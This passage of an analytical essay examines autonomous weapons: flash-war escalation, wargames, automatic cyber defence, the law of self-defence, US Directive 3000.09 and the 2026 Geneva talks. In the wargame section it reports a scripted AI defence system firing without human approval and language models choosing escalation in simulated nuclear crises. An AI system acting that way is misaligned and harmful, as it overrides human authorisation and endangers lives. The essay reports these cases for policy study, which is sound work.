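Altmann and Sauer describe a larger version of the same problem, in which two rivals deploy swarms of armed drones close together during a political crisis. The software would have a split second to respond to signs of an attack, and a side that waited might lose its drones before it could use them. A glint of sunlight, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could start the fighting. The rivals could not test beforehand how their swarms would interact. Altmann and Sauer conclude that such an exchange could turn a crisis into a war or escalate a war already under way. They limit this argument to opponents who both have such weapons.

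Writers call this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" on the American stock market on 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones, an index of large companies' share prices, lost nearly 9 per cent within minutes and recovered in less than an hour, as the journalist Joshua Keating recounts in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). Trading programs that responded to each other's moves played a large part. A program that sells when prices fall can be sensible, but its sales lower the price a little further, which may trigger the next program to sell. As with the patrols, each program correctly detects a real event that another program has caused.

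Altmann and Sauer give a smaller example from 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. Simple rules can produce such a price. If one program always matches its rival's price and the other always charges 25 per cent more, a $50 book passes $20 million after 58 rounds. Nobody bought the textbook, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in.

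According to Altmann and Sauer, "circuit breakers" suspended high-speed trading during the 2010 crash and prevented a further slide. Stock markets later added similar halts for individual stocks, the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law reports. During a halt, the programs have no new trades to respond to, and people have time to ask whether anything has happened to the company. If nothing has, buyers return, even if nobody has found the original error.

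A trading halt works because the exchange runs the market and can stop everyone at once. Nobody has that power over A and B. If A alone stops firing, its boats may be sunk while they wait, and B's officers may assume that A is reloading. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, but a telephone call is too slow to stop fighting that is over in 20 seconds.

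Either side can still break the loop by itself, since the loop needs both sides to continue. If B's guns had required an officer's approval, the shooting would have stopped after A's first burst. B might have lost a boat, which is bearable if nobody is on board. Arkin's argument that robots can let the other side shoot first applies here, because an uncrewed patrol can take a hit while people find out what happened.

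Experts reached a similar conclusion in an exercise run by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The scenario, described in Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, was a future crisis in the South China Sea with large uncrewed forces on both sides. The participants thought that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refused to. Tom Shugart, who convened the exercise, argued that American craft following such rules would at least not add to the confusion. This is expert judgement, and nobody has measured how much the rules would help.

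The comparison with the stock market is limited, because automatic weapons differ from trading programs in ways that both raise and lower the risk. Trading programs interact all day, and Altmann and Sauer note that small crashes and interventions happen daily, so regulators have plenty to learn from. Opposing automatic weapons rarely interact, which leaves militaries with less experience to draw on. A military exchange might end sooner than a market crash, since guns run out of ammunition and shells take time to arrive. But it could kill crews, and that loss can't be reversed, whereas share prices can recover within the hour.

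The crash shows that fast systems can each follow their rules and together produce a result nobody wanted, but it doesn't show how often weapons would do so. The flash-war literature cites no real case in which two states' automatic weapons set each other off, so most of the argument rests on analogy.

### Evidence from wargames

Wargames simulate this situation more directly. The best known is described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. Players represented China, the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future where all sides had autonomous weapons. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would make a conflict escalate just as fast.

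Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published a turn-by-turn account of a wargame. Japan and the United States held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic, and China only watched. On the advice of its AI, China then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent out uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft, China shot them down.

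Nobody had yet died when Japan and the United States decided to sink a crewed Chinese submarine. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which caused casualties and drove the ships out of range. Wong recalls that the first deaths made it "a different game".

RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) quotes the episode that best supports the idea of a flash war. Players had set their forces to "full auto" to show resolve, and when an unexpected situation arose, those forces attacked even though the players hadn't intended to use force.

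The Sasakawa account attributes the sinking of the crewed submarine to a decision by Japan and the United States. Much of the earlier escalation happened because the Americans misunderstood what the Chinese AI was trying to do and because both sides found it easy to risk a fight when only machines would be lost. Either cause could start a war even if events moved at human speed.

RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines decide and people fight. Japan and the United States came closer to the safer arrangement, but that arrangement left the initiative to China. RAND calls the report exploratory, and one game is limited evidence, since other players might have settled the dispute over the port.

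In autumn 2025, Keating played one of China's military leaders in a wargame run by the Hoover Institution. A naval commander asked for permission to switch on an AI system that would coordinate the defences of all the ships in the region. The system had been 95 per cent accurate in tests. Every group of players insisted that a person approve each shot, however dangerous the crisis became. In the script, the system then malfunctioned and fired without approval, killing Americans and bringing China and the United States close to war.

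The game shows how people might handle the aftermath of such an accident, and that policy staff in a conference room are reluctant to give up control. A ship's officers under attack might choose differently. The game can't show how likely such an accident is, because the organisers wrote it into the scenario. An earlier experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), compared how 107 national security experts and language models played a game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China.

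Games in which language models play national leaders have had contradictory results. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), no model chose a de-escalating move in 21 simulated nuclear crises. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a similar game, run only a few times, in which the models found ways to avoid war until the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The game then turned nuclear. In a Taiwan crisis described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI-led American team was more cautious than a human-led one. China invaded when it faced the AI-led team and backed down when it faced the human-led team.

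These games test how a model chooses a policy, not how a gun responds to a flash of light. There is little evidence overall on how AI affects nuclear stability. Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that researchers can't yet assess the effect empirically, because armed forces have only begun to use AI in this area.

### The false warning of September 1983

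The example people cite most often in favour of human judgement involved a much slower weapon. In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko showed American nuclear missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

Intercontinental missiles take up to half an hour to arrive, so Petrov had minutes to doubt the warning. He also knew that a real attack would probably be larger. If a rule had launched Soviet missiles one second after the warning, neither the time nor the knowledge would have helped. The officers in the strait had no time for such doubts, because B's guns fired back one second after A's.

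A false alarm on the American side four years earlier ended well because of routine checks rather than doubt like Petrov's. On 9 November 1979, someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded exercise attack beyond the headquarters of North American air defence, and fighter aircraft took off to meet it. According to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. Controllers recalled the aircraft, none of which carried nuclear weapons. Launching aircraft was also a good response to make quickly, because controllers can recall them, unlike a shell.

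Petrov's case can't prove that people generally judge warnings reliably. He didn't control the missiles, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war. The historical sample is also biased, because if a false alarm had caused a nuclear war, few historians would have survived to study it. The case doesn't show how often an officer like Petrov would dismiss a warning of a real attack. Horowitz adds that a future officer with a more impressive system might simply trust it.

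The case supports the more modest conclusion that, when there are minutes to spare, it is worth having someone who can question the warning, particularly if a mistake could not be undone.

### Automatic cyber defence

The case for responding at machine speed is strongest in computer networks. Unlike a shell, an attacking program has no flight time, and it can spread before a security analyst has opened the alert. Altmann and Sauer report that in 2016 the US deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, named cyber and electronic warfare as the areas where the United States would delegate authority to machines. He was less sure that the United States could limit delegation in other areas if a rival delegated more.

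*Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026) describes how this could work on naval ships. In a fast loop, software compares each component's behaviour with limits set by the system's owner. If a component strays outside them, the software can isolate it or restart it in a state known to be secure. It can also start a replacement first, so that the service continues. In a slow loop, a central team of analysts examines data from the whole network to work out what is happening. Finner and colleagues work for TNO, a Dutch research organisation that has built such software, but they acknowledge that most knowledge in the field is still conceptual.

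A needless restart usually causes only a short interruption, so the owner can set cautious limits and accept many false alarms, as with a reactor's automatic shutdown. A restart also happens inside the defender's network, so the attacker's systems have nothing to fire back at. But restarting a ship's steering in a narrow channel could run it aground, and isolating its radar during a missile attack could lead to its sinking. An attacker who knew the limits might trigger a restart at such a moment.

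The loop returns if the defence strikes back at the computer that seems to be attacking. That computer may belong to a hospital whose network the attacker has hijacked, or to a rival state whose own software then responds. *Flash Wars*, an article from the European Council on Foreign Relations, warns of chain reactions among cyber weapons that copy themselves and attack without human help.

False data can also cause a cyber incident to have physical effects. Finner and colleagues mention a 2021 case in which someone falsified position data so that NATO warships appeared to be entering Russia's main naval base, near occupied Crimea. A person could check such data by telephoning the fleet or looking at another source, but an automatic coastal battery triggered by the reported positions would have treated them as a target.

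### How automatic defence might calm a crisis

Automatic defences may also make war less likely. Governments sometimes strike first because they fear what will happen if they wait. Waiting is less dangerous if a reliable defence would stop most of an attack.

Suppose a commander thinks there is a probability q that the other side is about to attack. If she waits and the attack comes, H of her people die. If she strikes first, there will certainly be a war, in which W of them die. Counting only her own side's deaths, striking first is the less costly choice when:

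```
q × H > W,   which is the same as   q > W / H
```

With H at 300 and W at 100, she would strike if she thought an attack more than 33 per cent likely. An automatic defence that halves the deaths from a surprise attack lowers H to 150, and she would then need to be 67 per cent sure. If the defence cut H to 75, she would not strike first even if she were certain that an attack was coming.

This assumes that the defence leaves W unchanged, but the defence may also protect her from retaliation. A successful first strike leaves the enemy with fewer missiles, and the defence may stop nearly all of them. If H falls to 150 and W to 30, the threshold drops to 20 per cent, so she has more reason to strike first than with no defence. Altmann and Sauer count missile defence among the developments that threatened stability in the Cold War, and the superpowers agreed to limit it.

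A ship's close-in gun can defend against a few missiles but not a large salvo, so it does little to calm fears of a massive surprise attack. It is more useful in a tense encounter with one aircraft or patrol boat that might be about to fire. A captain who might otherwise feel that she has to shoot first can wait until a missile is actually on its way.

Automatic fire might also deter an adversary. Keating describes a thought experiment by Horowitz in which President Kennedy enforces the blockade of Cuba in 1962 with weapons that fire on any Soviet ship trying to pass. If Soviet leaders believed that nobody could stop the weapons in time, they might keep their ships away. But Kennedy also couldn't stop the weapons from firing on a ship that crossed the blockade line by mistake.

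A Soviet system called Perimeter presents the same choice on a larger scale. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass the authority to launch to local commanders. A leader who is sure of being able to retaliate even after a devastating attack can wait until a warning is confirmed. Horowitz likewise expects states to take fewer dangerous risks with AI the more confident they are that they could retaliate. But the reassurance depends on Perimeter never passing on launch authority because of a false reading and a broken communications link. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

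The safest arrangement for A and B would be guns that stop incoming shells or missiles automatically but leave any return fire to an officer. Each government would then have to convince the other that its guns were set that way. That is difficult because the setting is in the software, and a gun that fires back automatically can look exactly like one that doesn't.

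## What law and policy require of automatic defence

International law has no special rule for automatic guns. One body of law governs when a state may use force. Another, *international humanitarian law*, governs how armed forces fight once a conflict has begun. The use of an automatic gun must comply with both, and with the policies of the state that owns it. States have discussed in Geneva for 12 years whether they need new rules, and in 2026 they agreed on a list of what such rules could contain.

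### No moment for deliberation

The best-known test for using force in self-defence before an attack lands comes from a dispute between Britain and the United States over the steamboat *Caroline*. The boat had carried supplies to Canadian rebels and was moored on the American side of the Niagara River. In December 1837 a party from British Canada crossed the river at night, boarded the boat, set it on fire and sent it drifting towards the falls. At least one man died. Britain called the raid self-defence. In 1841 the US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain would have to show a necessity "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

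Webster's test was meant for a government's decision to use force on another state's territory, though its wording could also describe the Phalanx at work. Once two states are at war, a captain doesn't have to meet the test for every missile. Even in peacetime it matters little for a missile already in flight, because the UN Charter allows self-defence when an armed attack occurs, and a state that has launched a missile at a ship has normally begun one. The test matters most for a system that fires first, for example at an aircraft whose course looks threatening. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Charter allows a state to fire first at all.

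Webster also required Britain to show that warning the people on board would have been impracticable or useless, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight, and that they could not have tried to separate the innocent from the guilty. On this reading, lack of time excuses a state only if slower alternatives were not possible. A government would find that hard to show if its gun had fired on an approaching boat without warning when there were still two minutes left to act.

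A state can't rely on the formula if its own weapon settings removed the time to deliberate, because the necessity has to come from the threat. Suppose a state's gun fires one second after detecting an aircraft that needed another 60 seconds to become dangerous. Even if the aircraft was attacking, the state would have had a minute to deliberate if it had set the gun to wait, so the formula can't cover that shot.

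The legal consequences are less clear when the shortage of time results from older decisions, such as mounting a radar low or patrolling close to a hostile coast. Ships may sail in international waters, and a state doesn't lose its right to defend itself because it prepared badly. However, under the general law of state responsibility, a state can't plead necessity if it helped to create the emergency. Self-defence is a separate plea, so this is only an analogy. It would be reasonable to ask what people could have done with the equipment they had that day, without considering whether the state should have bought better radars.

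In the imagined strait, A's gun fired because sunlight flashed off a window, so there was no attack to defend against. In a 2003 judgment on American strikes against Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice called the requirement that self-defence be necessary "strict and objective". By that standard, A's honest mistake would not make its first shot lawful, though some lawyers would excuse a reasonable mistake.

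### Defensive fire is an attack

The most detailed rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Fire from a gun that only protects its own ship therefore counts as an attack, and its defensive purpose does not exempt it from these rules.

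Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible beforehand to verify that the target is military. After that, they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

The Protocol is less strict at sea. Its detailed rules mainly protect civilians on land, and for operations at sea or in the air Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions". A Phalanx on a ship far from shore therefore falls under a vaguer standard than the land version of the same gun used over a town. Several states with automatic defences, including the United States and Israel, have not joined the Protocol. Many of its rules still bind them as customary law, but they dispute how many. Türkiye, which has not joined either, said in Geneva that it did not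 accept certain formulations there as settled customary law, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026.

The text of Article 57 doesn't name who must cancel an attack. An operator can do it with 65 seconds before a slow missile gets too close, but no person can with two seconds per missile. Software could sometimes produce the same result by ceasing fire when a track turns away or when a friendly reply arrives late. But the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft from the Geneva talks, says the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The software check would count as a precaution that engineers and commanders had taken earlier.

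Article 57's duty to verify mostly prevents a captain from benefiting by knowing less. The words "becomes apparent" might seem to excuse a crew that isn't looking, but someone who chooses not to look has hardly done everything feasible to verify the target. For a slow missile, feasible steps include checking a flight plan or calling another ship. In a saturation attack, almost all the feasible steps come before the attack: learning when friendly aircraft are due back, setting the gun's limits and choosing the mode. The law accepts such advance judgement as a precaution but doesn't decide whether it is morally enough.

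Much then depends on what counts as one attack. If it is a single burst of fire, the duty to cancel lasts a second or two, which is too short for anyone to perform it. If it is the whole period the gun is on automatic, the captain has time to notice that the raid is over and must then switch the gun off. The second reading also makes a month on automatic near an air corridor hard to justify, because she would have to verify at the start an "attack" that could reach some 7,200 harmless aircraft, most of them not yet in the air. The two readings lead to nearly the same precautions when the gun is on automatic for ten minutes in an empty sea.

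Automatic weapons have caused fewer legal problems than they might have because armed forces have mostly used them where there are few civilians. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, expects machine learning to change this by extending autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places.

### The American exception

The United States has the most detailed public policy on such weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to build the weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. American officials have explained that "appropriate" is flexible and that the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. A person therefore need not approve each shot, and for the Phalanx, a captain's decision to switch it to automatic can be sufficient.

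The directive also sets firmer conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a system must complete its engagements within a timeframe consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator. It must also be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The first condition is close to a time limit on keeping a gun on automatic, though the commander chooses the length.

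The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons normally requires senior officials, including the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to approve such a weapon before it is developed and again before it is fielded. Automatic defences are the main exception. A weapon doesn't need this review if an operator supervises it, it targets only objects, and it provides local defence of a crewed base, ship or vehicle against time-critical or saturation attacks. It still needs testing and a legal review. The directive doesn't cover mines, the oldest automatic weapons.

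Two of the exception's terms are loose. The directive sets no time threshold for a time-critical attack, so an officer could apply the term to a boat that takes two minutes to arrive. It also defines a supervised weapon as one that lets operators stop engagements before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". A gun that fires within two seconds can meet this definition if the operator can prevent the second mistaken shot. The definition does not specify whether the loss of one airliner would be an acceptable level of damage.

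The 2012 version of the exception covered only crewed installations and platforms. The 2023 version extended it to supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects. This extension is harder to justify than the original exception. In the earlier example, the threshold for firing at a possible airliner was 25 per cent for a crewed ship. It rises to 99 per cent for an empty vessel that the commander values at one human life. An uncrewed boat can risk waiting, for the same reason that Arkin's robots could shoot second. The exception makes more sense if the boat carries the radar that protects a crewed ship nearby, because people could die if the boat were lost.

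A directive is also easier to change than a treaty. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV. That deadline passed in September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, or whether it will keep the exception unchanged.

The same report describes a revision of the doctrine for choosing targets, which the Pentagon approved in April but did not announce. According to the document, the older practice was for a human to initiate actions. A new chapter on the future envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible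 for obeying the law of war, whatever tools they use.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. In automatic mode, the Phalanx selects and strikes targets autonomously, so the statement holds only if the Phalanx's if-then code doesn't count as AI. For decades, ships have routinely used defences in which a machine starts the action while a person monitors it. That arrangement, a possible future in the doctrine, would be new for planned attacks, in which the attacker usually sets the pace and could leave time for a person to decide.

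### What states agreed in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draw up elements of an "instrument", a word that could mean anything from a binding treaty to a joint statement. On the afternoon of the group's deadline, 4 September 2026, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, suspended the meeting and proposed to "stop the clock". The group adopted its report in the early hours of the next day.

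The elements are not binding. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a later meeting, records the chair's summary of them. According to that summary, the elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon system is and affirm that humanitarian law applies to it. They also require control and human judgement to ensure that its use complies with the law, and include measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

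Automatic defences appear to fall within the description. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded the group's understanding of it hours before the adoption. A system is covered because of what it can do, and the group had declined to adopt proposals based on a system's purpose or main function. Being defensive would therefore not exempt the Phalanx. Having its limits set by a captain would not exempt it either, because the captain names only a class of targets, roughly "anything fast that is heading for us". A weapon falls outside the description if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation, but it is covered if they have named only a class and the system decides which members to engage.

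Being covered doesn't make the gun unlawful. Italy's delegate described the required control as something people exercise "directly or indirectly", which could include a captain's settings and her choice of mode. Türkiye said that the text should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of use. It also said it understood one of the draft's control measures as still allowing a system to protect itself within limits that a person had authorised beforehand. Türkiye was speaking only for itself, but a state can act on its own reading without other states' agreement.

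The earlier draft, the December 2025 text by the GGE on LAWS, was much more specific about what control involves. It listed limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements a system could carry out by itself. People also had to be able to deactivate the system in a timely manner, or it had to neutralise itself. These limits matter most for a ship's gun, because they distinguish leaving it on automatic for ten minutes in open sea from leaving it on for a month near an air corridor.

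Delegations' later statements leave it unclear whether the adopted text kept those limits. According to the chair, the text specifies how people exercise control and lists relevant measures. But Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. The December draft had included limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, but France listed these among the elements missing from the adopted text.

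Other losses are clearer. On 3 September, in the session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that he had removed a paragraph because delegations could not settle on its wording. Some objected to "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. According to Austria, the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things. The chair also replaced a requirement that people understand these systems with a requirement that the systems can be understood, since nobody can guarantee understanding. The change is sensible, but it means less is required of an operator who has to judge a classification in seconds.

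Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that on the last night Russia, the United States and others insisted on further cuts, which removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In August the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had listed the requirements on the last four among the parts that states had to keep. Their loss matters more for learned classifiers than for a gun with three written conditions. Human Rights Watch still considers the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

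### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC welcomed the draft but wants states to add two rules, which would treat missile defences differently from sentry guns. The first would ban autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The second would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons to *military objectives by nature*, meaning objects that are military in themselves, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

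The second rule is meant to deal with targets whose status changes. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. The bus may be a lawful target while the soldiers are on board, but a weapon ordered to hit it could arrive after they have left. A missile does not become a civilian object in flight, so an earlier decision to shoot it down is less likely to be out of date when the defensive weapon fires.

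The ICRC calls for a ban on weapons that automatically target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of unlawful harm to civilians, or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to spread to police work, where the law allows force only as a last resort, and to armed groups and criminals.

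The border between the two Koreas is probably the best case for guns that fire automatically at people, because few civilians go near it and anyone crossing is likely to be a soldier. But in November 2017 a North Korean soldier ran across it to defect while his own side shot at him. A gun that fired at anyone approaching from the north would have treated him as an attacker. Designers could try to make the gun recognise defectors, but a wounded man fleeing gunfire may not stop to raise his hands.

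An ICRC advocacy paper also proposes limiting where, for how long, in what situations and on what scale armed forces may use the weapons that remain legal. These limits are necessary even for missile defence, because a gun can't check what an object actually is. Near an air corridor, airliners may also meet the gun's conditions for firing, so a rule that allows fire only at missiles would be of little use without limits on place and time.

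### Two years to develop an instrument

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the convention. That is a majority of its parties, but the convention doesn't allow decisions by majority. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a count of 98 in November, midway through the conference that had to choose the next step.

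Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed treaty negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

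The resulting mandate gives experts two years, until 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. According to Anews, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out that a binding protocol remains possible. The ICRC regretted that states had missed the chance to start treaty negotiations at once. The new mandate goes further than the last one, which required only elements of an instrument, but the states that opposed a treaty in November can do so again in 2028.

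At the September preparatory meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions and expected these weapons to reduce harm. It accepted that human control is important for obeying the law, but wanted each state to choose its form. But a commander could then describe almost any arrangement as human control, including a veto that nobody has time to use.

Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules and had sought flexibility on human judgement. The US delegate nevertheless praised the September text and asked for a multi-year mandate with more meeting time. In the United Nations transcript, the delegate proposes subgroups on legal and technical questions, further work on how existing law applies, and voluntary exchanges about how states carry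 out their obligations.

Supporters of a treaty saw proposals of this kind as requests for delay. Austria warned that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the open questions. Both sides have a point. There is no agreement on how Article 57 applies to a gun that fires within two seconds, and lawyers and engineers would have to work that out under a treaty too. But they could do it during negotiations, with a deadline and a text to work from.

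### A ship's gun and a sentry gun

These rules differ little over a supervised ship's gun that shoots at missiles. They differ a great deal over a sentry gun that fires at people by itself:

| Rules | Ship's gun against missiles | Sentry gun against people |
|---|---|---|
| Existing humanitarian law | Lawful with reasonable precautions, most of them taken beforehand | No specific ban, but very hard to use lawfully |
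| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Allowed without senior review if an operator supervises it | Needs senior review, even with a supervisor |
| Geneva elements (2026, not binding) | Allowed if control and human judgement ensure that its use is lawful | The same condition, with no separate ban |
| ICRC proposal | Allowed, with limits on place, time and use | Banned |

Sentry guns are hard to use under existing law because their users must spare civilians and anyone who is wounded or surrendering and, if in doubt about someone's status, must treat that person as a civilian. A sensor that detects only that a person is approaching can't make any of these distinctions. The operator could make them, but only by looking before the gun fires.

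Crewed boats fit poorly under both the American exception and the ICRC's restriction. The exception counts a boat as an object even though there are people inside it. The restriction would allow automatic fire at a warship but not at a smuggler's speedboat. A ship's radar may not be able to tell the two apart, though an officer usually can in the two minutes a boat takes to close in.

A defender would also lose fairly little by following the strictest rule in the table. The ban applies to a sentry gun that chooses its own targets, so an army could keep the same gun, with its cameras and aiming software, and have a guard select each target. Under the American directive, such a weapon is semi-autonomous because it engages only targets or groups that "have been selected by a human operator" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, 2024). In the earlier checkpoint example,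 a person takes about 50 seconds to walk the 70 metres, and a guard watching the camera could use that time to call out a warning and see how the person responds.
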